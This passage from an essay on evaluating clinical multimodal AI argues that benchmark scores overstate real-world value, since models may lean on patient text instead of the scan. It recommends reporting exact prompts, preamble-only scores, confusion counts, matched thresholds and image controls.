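A model that reads scans accurately and ignores false notes may still not help patients. *Position*, a paper on clinical AI from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, points out that many health AI systems with strong accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark results have brought clinical benefits. It recommends using benchmarks to choose promising models for further study, but not to justify deploying them.

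Part of the difficulty is that benchmark tasks are tidier than clinical ones. A team at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, built the BRIDGE benchmark from health records, case reports and consultations between patients and doctors. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), top models can score around 92 on medical examinations but reached at most 44.8% on BRIDGE. The two scores come from different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much ability a model loses in a hospital, but it does suggest that an examination score is a poor guide to performance on real records. BRIDGE tests only text, not images.

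Other difficulties have little to do with accuracy. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, mentions the lack of evidence from randomised trials, doubts about whether AI is a better investment than a new scanner, and a poor fit with how clinicians work. He argues that researchers tend to build systems that support decisions, while clinicians want help with administration. Settling these points requires a trial that compares patients' outcomes, or at least doctors' decisions, with and without the system, rather than an improved benchmark.

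### Objections

One objection is that doctors use the patient's history too. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough will look for pneumonia, and nobody calls that a shortcut. Relying on the text can even be the best approach. In Restrepo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the X-ray. If its errors on the two were independent, the answer from the text would be right about 71% of the time when the two answers disagreed.

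Doctors order a scan to learn something the history doesn't tell them. Suppose the history makes pneumonia 80% likely, which is odds of 4 to 1. A model's X-ray report also suggests pneumonia, and the doctor treats this as separate evidence of the same strength. The odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If the model based its report only on the history, the probability should have stayed at 80%. The diagnosis may well be correct, but the report has made the doctor more confident for no good reason. Models can still use the history, but we need to find out how much the scan adds to it.

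A one-sentence preamble that makes a small model identify far more patients with depression could still be useful in a clinic, whatever the reason it works. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the preamble raised accuracy as well as F1. But if it works without the scan, the clinic doesn't need the scan, which is the expensive part. Tuning the decision threshold would also be a more reliable way to get the same benefit, since the preamble lowered the F1 of other models. And the preamble would be false whenever no scan existed, which could lead the model to invent findings.

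Another limitation is that the tested models are old. The MRI study used open models that are small by current standards, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. Newer models have related faults. Gemini 4 Argon almost never mentioned a missing image in Han and colleagues' test, and it often reported lesions that Gurram and colleagues had erased. Neither result shows that a sentence about MRI would change Gemini's diagnoses, and the effect may not be as large in current models as it was in a model with 3 billion parameters.

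The benchmarks' faults don't go away when the models improve. Asadi and colleagues expect them to get worse, because as models get better at reasoning from text, that ability can more easily hide weaknesses in reading images.

A related objection is that larger models are less sensitive to wording, so the framing effect may be a problem only for small ones. Restrepo and colleagues found some support for this. They asked the same question in four styles, such as a consultation request and a checklist, and measured the agreement among each model's answers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-5 scored 0.75 and Janus-Pro-7B scored 0.05. GPT-5 was also less affected by older reports added to the record. Adding five reports lowered its accuracy from 0.86 to 0.84 and LLaVA-1.5's from 0.79 to 0.66.

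But GPT-5 is also one of the models that followed the wrong patient's text almost completely. Stable answers under rewording don't show that a model is using the image, since a model that relies entirely on the text can be very stable. Even if the framing effect is small for a large model, its multimodal gain may have little to do with the scan.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should publish the exact prompt for every condition, including the system instructions and any line stating the number of attachments, because a label such as "text only" can describe very different prompts. It should also report a preamble-only score, from prompts that announce a scan but don't include one, so readers can separate the effect of announcing a scan from the effect of adding one.

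A paper that reports an F1 score should also give the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, because two equal F1 scores can have very different consequences. The table shows what two of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's nearly equal scores on the depression data would mean in a clinic where 5% of people are depressed, if the model correctly identified the same shares of ill and healthy people as in the study.

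| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | F1 in the study (40% ill) | F1 in the clinic (5% ill) | Correct "ill" answers in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble-only | 0.728 | 0.46 | 36% |
| Full input | 0.723 | 0.21 | 12% |

In the clinic, the full input would produce about 306 false alarms per 1,000 people, compared with 55 for the preamble alone. Readers can calculate this difference from the counts, but not from the two F1 scores. The counts should also include refusals, empty responses and answers in the wrong format, listed separately from wrong answers.

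To find out whether the scan helps the model tell ill people from healthy ones, the evaluation should compare conditions at matched thresholds. One way is to use separate patients to set each condition's cut-off so that the same share of healthy people, such as 5%, gets a false alarm, and then compare how many ill people the model finds in each condition.

The evaluation also needs image controls, including at least one that looks like a normal input, such as another patient's scan. For multiple-choice tests, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing four scores: with the full input, with only the options, without the image, and without the question. They also ask benchmark creators to record where each question came from, which clues it may contain, what edits were made, and whether an expert has checked the result.

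If the model will read scans alongside patients' records, some of the test records should contain a mistake that the scan contradicts. The score on those cases should be reported separately, because if there are only a few, a model could get them all wrong with little effect on its overall score.
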